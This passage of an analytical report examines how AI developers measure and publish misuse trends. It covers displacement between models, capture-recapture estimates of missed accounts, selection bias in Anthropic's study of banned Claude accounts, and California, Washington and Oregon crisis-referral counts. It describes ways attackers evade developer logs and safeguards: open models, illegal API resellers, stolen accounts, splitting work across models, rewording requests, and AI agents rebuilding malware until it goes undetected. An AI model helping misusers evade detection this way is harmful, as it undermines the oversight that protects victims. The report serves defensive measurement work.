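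Outside evidence may also arrive late. On 3 November, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws. The NCSC announced the marked rise on 24 November. The two statements may concern different kinds of attack, but evidence from victims also takes time to reach an agency and form a pattern. A developer that checked its September figures in early November might have found no outside support for a rise that the NCSC confirmed three weeks later.

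Investigators also have to recognise that an attacker used AI, so labelling drift can affect their counts as well as the developer's. The NCSC linked the rise to agentic offensive frameworks, software originally built for authorised security tests that lets AI agents carry out attacks. The agency said these frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, though future versions might be stealthier. As investigators learn the signs of a popular framework, they may attribute more attacks to AI even if attackers use it no more than before. If attackers then switch to a stealthier framework, the recorded number could fall while attacks continue.

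### What the attack figures say about one developer

If a developer's logs show that requests for malware have doubled since September, the British and Japanese evidence makes it more likely that at least some of the rise is real, because attacks rose elsewhere at the same time. It can't show how much of the doubling came from attackers and how much from other causes, such as a new labeller. Another developer's flat figures could also be accurate, since the attackers may have used other models.

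AI's role in the cyberattacks in Japan is partly inferred. ScanNetSecurity reports that the country's National Cybersecurity Office considers it possible that attackers used AI to research targets and break in. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* describes concern that the attackers used Chinese-developed AI. If they did, most of the relevant requests would be missing from OpenAI's and Anthropic's logs.

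Developers can learn more by matching individual cases with outside reports than by comparing national totals, which can't show whether a particular account belonged to an attacker. In October 2025 OpenAI described Chinese-language accounts whose activity overlapped with hacking groups that two security companies, Proofpoint and Volexity, had already reported. In at least one case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly been used to send phishing messages, which is good evidence that the account belonged to a real attacker.

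Matching an account to a known attacker doesn't prove that the model contributed to a particular attack. OpenAI found Korean-language accounts that overlapped with a campaign described by Trellix, a security company, but found no evidence that its models had generated the malicious programs used in that campaign. The operators might have written those programs themselves or used another model.

### Misuse that leaves the log

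People who misuse a developer's model can pursue the same aims by switching to an open model, which moves their misuse out of the developer's logs, or by going through an illegal API reseller, which can hide it there. The NCSC attributed the low cost of AI-assisted attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer sends no requests to the developer, so the developer has nothing to count. Requests made through resold access are logged, but under the reseller's account. If 50 attackers each close an account and buy access through one reseller, the number of misusing accounts falls from 50 to 1, while the number of harmful requests may stay the same. Requests made with stolen access appear under an innocent customer's name. Banning that customer would add to the enforcement figures without identifying the thief,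 who could continue with another stolen account.

Attackers can also divide their work between models. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI said it was increasingly disrupting groups that appeared to do this. A likely Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. The Chinese-language phishing group asked ChatGPT how it could automate more of its work with the Chinese model DeepSeek. OpenAI could not confirm whether the group went ahead or which model it finally used. In both cases, ChatGPT's logs might contain only the preparation.

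The October report also linked an operation Anthropic had exposed in 2025 to the group behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published details. This may be displacement, in which a ban or refusal at one company moves misuse to another, but the group could have been using both companies' models all along.

OpenAI repeated the point in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026), which says that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation and gives a Chinese influence operator as an example. In what appears to be the same case, ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user also asked it to edit status reports on wider covert operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused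 to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). In a count of refusals, this case would be a success for the safeguards, but the status reports pointed to a much larger effort that did not depend on ChatGPT's answer to that one request.

These cases show that some groups combine models, but not how common this is, because OpenAI investigated selected groups and did not publish the share that used several models. By October 2025 it had reported on more than 40 networks. OpenAI may also have become better at noticing signs that a group used other models.

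Displacement could make a small improvement look large. Suppose 600 fraudsters use developer A and 400 use developer B. A tightens its refusals, and 300 of its fraudsters leave. Of these, 60 give up, 140 go to B and 100 switch to a downloadable model.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 600 | 300 | −50% |
| Developer B | 400 | 540 | +35% |
| Both developers' logs | 1,000 | 840 | −16% |
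| Downloadable model, no log | 0 | 100 | |
| All fraudsters | 1,000 | 940 | −6% |

Company A's figure is correct for A, but most of the people who left are still committing fraud. Adding company B's figure captures some of those who moved but misses those using the downloadable model. The total also double-counts people who use both companies. If 100 fraudsters who each used one company's model start using both, the two counts add up to 200, although there are still only 100 fraudsters.

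A steady fraud rate outside would be consistent with displacement but wouldn't prove it, because A's labeller might have started to miss more cases. The evidence for displacement would be stronger if new offenders arrived at B soon after A's change and some of them could be matched to accounts that had left A.

### Estimating the accounts that nobody found

If tips come from a source separate from the developer's classifiers, the developer can use them to estimate how many misusing accounts the classifiers missed. The method is capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

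Suppose a developer's classifiers find 400 misusing accounts in a quarter. Other companies send tips about 100 accounts, and 40 of these are already on the classifiers' list. The classifiers therefore found 40% of the accounts in the tips. If they also found 40% of all misusing accounts, the total is 400 ÷ 0.4, or 1,000. As a formula,

estimated total = found by classifiers × found by tips ÷ found by both = 400 × 100 ÷ 40 = 1,000.

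The next quarter, the classifiers find only 200 accounts:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Found by classifiers | 400 | 200 |
| Found by tips | 100 | 100 |
| Found by both | 40 | 20 |
| Share of tipped accounts that the classifiers found | 40% | 20% |
| Estimated total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Estimated number that neither found | 540 | 720 |

The tips suggest that the number of misusing accounts stayed the same while the classifiers' recall fell by half, perhaps because users had changed their wording. A chart of detections alone would make it look as if misuse had fallen by half.

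The two estimates are less precise than they look, because they depend on overlaps of 40 and 20 accounts. With a standard correction for small samples, the 95% range is roughly 770 to 1,200 in the first quarter and 630 to 1,300 in the second. The true change could be between a fall of about a third and a rise of about a half. If the method's assumptions hold, the figures are evidence against a fall by half.

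The most important assumption is independence. An account that appears in a tip must be no more and no less likely than other misusing accounts to be on the classifiers' list. In practice, careless offenders are often easier for everyone to find. Suppose there really are 1,000 misusing accounts, half careless and half careful. The classifiers find 60% of the careless ones and 20% of the careful ones, while tips find 16% and 4%. The lists again contain 400 and 100 accounts, but the expected overlap is

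500 × 0.6 × 0.16 + 500 × 0.2 × 0.04 = 52.

The estimate is then 400 × 100 ÷ 52, or about 770, which is 23% too low. When the same accounts are easy for both sources to find, the overlap is too large and the estimate too small. The estimate is too large if partners mostly send tips about accounts that the classifiers tend to miss. If only 10 of the 100 tipped accounts were on the classifiers' list, the estimate would be 4,000.

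A constant error would matter less for a trend, but the dependence between the sources can change. Suppose the developer trains its classifiers on past tips, so that they now find 80 of the 100 tipped accounts while still finding 400 in total. The estimate drops from 1,000 to 500 because the classifiers now find more of the same accounts as the partners, and this makes misuse appear to have halved.

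Mistakes in the lists also change the estimate. If 100 of the 400 accounts on the classifiers' list are innocent and none of them appears in a tip, the estimate should be 300 × 100 ÷ 40, or 750, instead of 1,000. If the developer instead fails to match 10 of the 40 shared accounts because the tips use different names, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,333. Reviewers should therefore confirm the accounts on both lists. The developer should also record what its classifiers had found before each tip arrived, because an investigation prompted by a tip would otherwise create an overlap.

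Even a perfect estimate covers only accounts that had some chance of appearing in both sources. It leaves out people who use downloadable models, and it counts accounts rather than people, so 50 customers sharing one reseller's account would count as one.

### When two sources share the same data

Outside evidence can also repeat a developer's own findings. OpenAI said it had shared technical details of the Russian-language malware accounts with industry partners. If a partner searched for those details and later sent OpenAI a list of suspicious accounts, the list would partly reflect OpenAI's original detection. In a capture-recapture calculation, this would enlarge the overlap between the two sources and make the estimated total too low.

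Published statistics can have the same problem. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) finds that the median attacker used or researched AI for 15 documented attack techniques. Anthropic's study of accounts it had banned, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), gives a median of 16. A reader might take the close match as independent confirmation, especially since Verizon draws on almost a hundred contributors and more than 22,000 confirmed breaches.

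But the two medians come largely from the same data. Guru and colleagues state that Anthropic gave Verizon an analysis of 11 months of its data on attackers, then extended the analysis to 12 months for its own study. Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap* (2026) reports 793 attackers in the Verizon analysis, and Anthropic's study has 832 accounts. Any bias in how Anthropic found and selected those accounts would affect both results, so their agreement is almost no evidence that attackers elsewhere behave the same way.

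Readers who see only the highlights could easily miss this. Verizon thanks two Anthropic researchers in its introduction, but its summary of key findings gives the median without a source. Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), doesn't mention Anthropic.

Other parts of Verizon's report are much more independent of Anthropic's classifiers. For example, Verizon found that in 31% of breaches, attackers first got in by exploiting software vulnerabilities. That figure covers attacks with and without AI, so it can't confirm a trend in misuse of Claude. The two datasets also overlap by only eight months, because Verizon's main data end in October 2025 and Anthropic's accounts run from March 2025 to March 2026.

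## Judging the misuse trends that AI developers publish

The study of banned Claude accounts that Anthropic shared with Verizon also contains an unusually specific claim about a trend. Anthropic rated 33.5% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year it studied and 56.1% in the second half. Outsiders can't run a holdout or relabel the logs to check this, but they can ask how Anthropic chose the accounts, what it measured and what else changed during the year. Most publications about misuse give them less to examine because they describe selected cases or count bans.

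### Cases chosen because they are unusual

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. In one, a Russian-speaking espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware until it went undetected. A detailed case like this is good evidence that an attack happened and how it worked, but it doesn't show how common such attacks are. Anthropic acknowledges that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found.

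The company still makes claims about trends. It concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers and that AI operates increasingly autonomously in cyber operations. It also writes that a method it documented in November 2025, in which AI agents carry out most steps of an attack, has spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

A handful of cases can support some of these claims. To show that unskilled people can now run sophisticated attacks, Anthropic needs only a few solid examples and its investigators' judgement that the same campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. To show that the method has spread to every class of attacker, it needs at least one example from each class. That spread is also plausible because anyone can download software, such as PentAGI, that reproduces much of the method.

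The claim about growing autonomy is weaker. Anthropic bases it on the fact that AI carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the operations in the report, but the company chose those operations partly for their novelty. Suppose a developer investigates 1,000 operations one year and 4,000 the next, and 0.2% are highly autonomous in both years. Each year it publishes the ten most striking cases, including all the highly autonomous ones. The first report will contain 2 autonomous operations out of 10 and the second will contain 8, although their share of all operations has not changed.

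OpenAI's threat reports have the same limits. The running total of networks OpenAI has disrupted can only go up, and how fast it rises depends partly on how many networks the company has the staff to investigate.

Ban counts mainly measure enforcement, though they don't depend on which cases investigators find interesting. A total for all violations also can't show whether cyberattacks became more serious. To find out, a developer has to apply the same measure to many accounts over time, as Anthropic did in the study it shared with Verizon.

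### How Anthropic scored 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues studied accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Automated safeguards and human investigators had helped find them. The researchers kept the 832 accounts with enough detail to classify. They extracted the attackers' methods from a summary of each account's activity and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack techniques. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

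They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts. The last column of the table lists changes that could raise a score even if the attacker's aims and skill stayed the same.

| Part of the score | Points | What raises it | Other changes that could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear intent, technical skill, outside intelligence about the attacker, attempts to avoid detection | A new version of Claude, which grades the skill, or more tips from partners |
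| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model able to help with the harm, and an interface that can automate it | A more capable model, or a move from the chatbot to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent |
| Impact | 0–30 | Scores from safety classifiers, and investigators' view of actual or possible consequences | A new classifier, or more time to investigate each account |

Security analysts often multiply such parts, so a zero in any one makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, so someone who builds working malware with Claude but has no known victim still gets a substantial score. This suits a system for deciding which accounts need attention, but the researchers note that it also means the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

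Risk scores can therefore rise without an increase in damage. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), its yearly report on data breaches, gives an example. In Anthropic's data, phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network. Yet in Verizon's own records, phishing's share of the ways attackers first got in has barely changed in several years. Attackers may be using Claude to write phishing messages without deceiving more employees, though Verizon adds that its data do not cover fraud against individuals.

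"Medium risk or higher" also sounds more alarming than it should. Verizon reports that fewer than 1% of the accounts in the slightly smaller set it analysed were rated high or critical. Almost all the accounts in the "medium or higher" group were therefore medium, and the rise from 33.5% to 56.1% mostly reflects a larger share of accounts being rated medium instead of low.

Roughly a third of accounts scored above that line in one half-year and more than half did in the next, so the line must be near the middle of the scores, where many accounts are clustered. A small increase in everyone's score could therefore move many accounts above it. For example, if the scores followed a bell curve with a hypothetical standard deviation of 10 points, adding about 6 points to every account would produce the entire rise.

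Guru and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the grade for technical skill. When they removed it, the top six accounts stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 barely changed (its correlation with the original was 0.96). This check supports the ranking more than the trend, because the model, the interface and the classifiers also affect the score, and the researchers report no similar check for those.

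### More work inside victims' networks

The techniques changed much less over the year than the scores. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Only 8.7% of all observations fell into four categories typical of the later stages of an attack, including data theft and lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others in a network). Guru and colleagues say this concentration on the early stages was stable throughout the year.

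The researchers' case for a real change in attackers' behaviour depends on smaller shifts. Account discovery, in which an intruder looks up the user accounts on a system, rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Development of malware and other tools fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. The two techniques that increased imply that the attacker is already inside a victim's network. The researchers also saw more people with low or moderate skill using Claude during live attacks. Previously, such people had mainly used it to prepare.

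These shifts fit the claim, but they are small compared with the rise in scores. Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score, and only 54 accounts used Claude for it all year. If each half of the study contained 416 accounts, the number rated medium or higher rose by about 94. Even if all 54 accounts were in the second half and would otherwise have been rated low, they would explain only slightly more than half of that increase. Guru and colleagues also mention growth in stolen credentials and in web shells, which are hidden programs for controlling a hacked server, but they give no half-yearly counts for either in the text.

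They acknowledge that improved threat detection "may have contributed to this increase". How much it would have had to contribute is possible to calculate.

### What selection alone could produce

The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. With 416 accounts in each half, the 95% range for an increase of 22.6 percentage points would run from about 16 to 29. A more serious possibility is that the kinds of accounts entering the sample changed.

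Let q be the true share of riskier accounts, meaning those that would rate medium or higher, among all accounts that misuse Claude for cyberattacks. Let a be the chance that a riskier account enters the sample, and b the chance that a low-risk one does. To enter, an account has to be found, banned and documented well enough to classify. The odds, or the number of riskier accounts in the sample divided by the number of low-risk ones, are then

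observed odds = [q ÷ (1 − q)] × (a ÷ b).

In Anthropic's study, the odds rose from 0.335 ÷ 0.665 = 0.50 to 0.561 ÷ 0.439 = 1.28, a factor of about 2.5. If q and the scoring stayed the same, a ÷ b must have risen by the same factor.

For example, suppose 1,000 riskier and 2,000 low-risk accounts misuse Claude in each half-year. In the first half-year, 10% of each group enters the sample, so it contains 100 riskier accounts and 200 low-risk ones, and 33% are riskier. In the second, detection improves and 25% of the riskier accounts enter, but still only 10% of the low-risk ones. The sample now contains 250 riskier accounts and 200 low-risk ones, so 56% are riskier, even though the attackers are the same.

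A smaller change in selection would explain part of the rise. The table shows what the second half's 56.1% would have been if the riskier accounts' chance of entering the sample, relative to other accounts, had not changed since the first half.

| Increase in a ÷ b between the halves | Share of riskier accounts, adjusted | Change from 33.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | +22.6 points |
| 1.5-fold | 46.0% | +12.5 points |
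| 2-fold | 39.0% | +5.5 points |
| 2.5-fold | 33.8% | +0.3 points |
| 3-fold | 29.9% | −3.6 points |

A 2.5-fold change could come from two separate changes of about 1.6-fold each, and several things changed during the year. Anthropic improved its detection, though the study does not give dates. The company also released more capable models, which could add points for the model's ability to help. Its investigators may also have looked harder for similar accounts after the company publicly described a largely automated espionage campaign in November 2025.

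Claude Code could have affected both the scores and the selection of accounts. Anthropic had only recently introduced it when the study began, and 80% of the accounts in the study used it. Accounts score more points for using Claude Code than for using the chatbot. An agent also leaves a record of commands and results, which gives investigators more to classify than a short chat does. The study included only well-documented accounts, so more accounts could have qualified as people moved to Claude Code.

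Two findings count against these explanations. First, accounts that used only the chatbot, only the API or only agentic coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. If the interface had a large effect on the score, the profiles would probably differ, although only about 166 accounts did not use Claude Code, so the comparison could miss a moderate difference. Second, the median number of techniques per account stayed at 16. If fuller records had caused the rise, investigators would probably have found more techniques per account.

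The shift towards work inside networks is weaker evidence against a selection effect than it first appears. Accounts that do this work tend to score higher, so anything that brought more high-scoring accounts into the sample would also have brought in more of this work. The shift and the rise in scores are therefore not independent.

At least part of the rise is probably real, given the live attacks that Anthropic's investigators describe. But the study does not establish that the riskier share of all attackers grew 1.7-fold, which is how a reader might interpret the headline figure. It also cannot support Guru and colleagues' statement that more people are using AI for cyber operations, because the number of well-documented bans depends on how many accounts Anthropic finds and investigates.

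### Figures that would settle the question

Anthropic could test the effect of better detection by applying its March 2025 detection rules to every account in the study. Suppose the old rules would have caught 300 of the 416 accounts in the second half, and 45% of those were rated medium or higher. With detection held constant, the share would have risen from 33.5% to 45%. That would be half of the full increase, and new detection methods would account for the rest.

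That test would not cover the accounts that Anthropic excluded for lack of detail. To check their effect, the company could publish its total cyber bans for each half-year, including the excluded accounts, and have investigators give a rough rating to a random sample of those accounts. If riskier accounts were twice as likely as low-risk ones to be included in both half-years, the exclusions would distort the odds in each half-year but not the proportional change between them.

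Investigators could check the scoring by rescoring a random mix of accounts from both halves without knowing the dates, using the same version of Claude as a grader and the same classifiers. Publishing the three parts of the score separately would also help, because a rise mainly in "vulnerability" would suggest that models and interfaces had changed, while a rise mainly in "threat" would be better evidence that the attackers had.

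The next edition of the study will be even harder to compare with this one. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic is expanding its classifiers to catch techniques that go with high scores. This makes sense for safety, but it will probably bring more high-scoring accounts into next year's sample even if attackers behave as before.

### What to publish alongside a trend

Readers can judge almost any misuse trend if the developer publishes seven things with it. The last column shows how the text of Anthropic's study, which gives more detail than most, compares with this list.

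| What to publish | What it allows a reader to check | The study of 832 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the harm and the unit | Whether two figures count the same thing | Gives the parts of the score, but no cut-off between low and medium |
| Denominator | Whether the rate refers to users, messages or only known offenders | 832 selected accounts, with no split between the halves |
| Sample coverage | Whether misuse could have moved into or out of the sample | States the selection rule, but not how many accounts it excluded |
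| Labeller version and error rates | Whether the labeller changed | One version of ATT&CK throughout, but no versions for the classifiers or the Claude grader |
| Dated product changes | Whether a jump coincides with a launch | None |
| Intervals | Whether chance could explain the change | None |
| Old and new series over an overlap | How much a change of method moved the figure | None |

A developer with time for only one improvement after a change of method should usually publish the results for a period labelled by both the old and new methods. Readers can then allow for the switch without knowing how either labeller works. If the developer says only that "our methods have improved", readers know that the series is unreliable but can't tell how much the change shifted the figures, or in which direction.

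Publishing some of this information can help people misuse the product. If a developer announces that its labeller misses many reworded requests for fraud, fraudsters learn that rewording may help them avoid detection. If it publishes the exact date of a classifier update, someone can compare what got through the day before with what got through the day after. This is a realistic worry because the Russian-speaking espionage group already ran an automated version of that comparison against security products.

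Detailed figures can also expose users. A monthly table broken down by product, country and language might show that three people in one group had signs of psychosis. An employer or relative who knows someone in that group who uses the product could guess that this person is one of the three. Developers can merge small groups, round the counts and publish only quarterly figures, but this hides some short-lived changes.

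Neither danger justifies withholding everything. Publishing a denominator, an interval or a ratio between two labellers does not help anyone word a request. Anthropic's September report names attackers' tools, aliases and methods, which are much more sensitive, because defenders can use that information. The developer could give an independent auditor full access to details that would help attackers, such as recall for each kind of request, and publish only the auditor's conclusion about the trend.

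California will soon try a version of this arrangement for child safety. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) describes a law signed on 10 September 2026 that requires independent audits of companion chatbots that children can use. The audit reports submitted to the attorney general stay confidential, but from 2028 the attorney general will publish a yearly report on the audits. These audits check compliance with the law, not the accuracy of misuse trends, but keeping the details private and publishing the findings could work for both.

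The law could also make it easier for companies to publish the dates of their product changes. From 1 July 2027, operators must document a risk assessment before they release a new chatbot or make a "substantial modification", which includes any update that materially changes how the chatbot works. Companies that allow child users will therefore already have a list of their major changes.

### A count of crisis referrals

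Lawmakers have started to require figures from chatbot companies, and a count that seems simple can depend heavily on how a company designs its product. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. This definition can cover general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, *AB 1988* (2026).

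Under SB 243, the operator of a companion chatbot must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include showing a notification that refers users to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline, if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. From 1 July 2027, the operator must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these notifications it issued in the previous calendar year. The office will post the data online.

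This number depends on the product's design as well as on users' distress, though a reader could easily take it as a measure of distress alone. Suppose 10,000 users each express suicidal thoughts in five conversations a year, with four such messages per conversation. The table shows how many notifications four designs would produce.

| Design of the chatbot | Notifications in the yearly report |
|---|---|
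| A notification after every such message | 200,000 |
| One per conversation | 50,000 |
| One per conversation, with a classifier that misses 40% of the conversations | 30,000 |
| One per user per year | 10,000 |

The amount of distress is the same in every row. A company that switched from one notification per conversation to one after every message would report a fourfold rise. Someone who ranked companies by their counts might conclude that the most cautious company had the most troubled users, or that the company with the worst classifier had relatively few.

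Dividing the count of notifications by the number of users would help readers compare large and small companies, but SB 243 doesn't require operators to report how many users they have. The report must include only the listed items, which are the count of notifications and descriptions of the operator's procedures. The law separately requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, but the results are not among the listed items. A company that wanted to publish its number of users, or the number of different people who received a notification, would have to do so elsewhere.

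An earlier draft of SB 243 would have produced more informative figures. According to the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood in July 2025, operators would have had to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject, and to undergo regular audits by independent third parties. The number of detections still depends on a classifier, but not on how often the product displays a hotline number. Counting how often the chatbot raised suicide would have measured the model's behaviour directly. TechNet and other trade groups objected that the reports and audits would be expensive for general-purpose models without reducing much risk. By early September, according to another analysis from the California Legislature, the bill called for a count of referrals instead.

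The first report will cover 2026, so nobody will be able to compare two years until 2028. By then the series may contain a break. SB 1119, the child-safety law signed in September 2026, left the wording on notifications unchanged but adds duties from 1 July 2027, halfway through the second year of data. Operators of chatbots that allow children must offer them timely crisis referrals, which could raise the count if operators include those referrals. The law also limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours per day, which could lower the count by giving them fewer chances to trigger a notification.

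Another proposal, AB 1988, would affect the count more directly. The bill, which a California Assembly committee considered in April 2026, would make a chatbot stop replying to a user who twice expressed credible intent to harm themselves or others within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the case. Someone who would otherwise have triggered ten notifications in one evening might then trigger only one or two. The bill would also require yearly reports on these pauses from 2028, adding another figure that depends on the product's design.

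### Similar duties elsewhere

Two more US states passed laws with similar counts in 2026. Washington's governor signed House Bill 2225 on 24 March (Fisher Phillips, *Controlling Companion Chatbots*), and Oregon's Senate Bill 1546 is dated 31 March (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California, SB 243 | Washington, HB 2225 | Oregon, SB 1546 |
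|---|---|---|---|
| What operators count | Notifications that refer users to crisis services | Notifications that refer users to crisis resources | Referrals to crisis resources |
| Where the figure appears | Report to a state office, which posts the data | Operator's website and apps | Operator's website |
| When | Every year from 1 July 2027 | Every year, for the previous calendar year | By 31 December each year |

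The three figures may differ even for the same chatbot. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* explains that Washington's procedures must also identify signs of eating disorders, which California's law does not mention. A company that sends those users to a crisis line could report more referrals in Washington than in California, even for the same users. Washington's first figures may also not be comparable across companies. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* points out that the law leaves unclear whether operators should count notifications from before it took effect, so for 2026 one company might publish a full year's count and another might publish zero.

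Oregon also requires operators to describe how clinical best practice guides the chatbot when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*. That description could help a reader understand why one company makes repeated referrals and another makes only one. However, the law does not require operators to report how many users received more than one referral.

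The European Union's Digital Services Act requires many online services to report at least once a year on how they moderate content, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. It was written mainly for services that carry or host users' posts, so it fits private chatbot conversations poorly. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, who therefore receive individual cases rather than a rate. Neither law requires an equivalent of the crisis-referral count, but a requirement for error rates like the one in the Digital Services Act would fill one of the largest gaps in the American laws.
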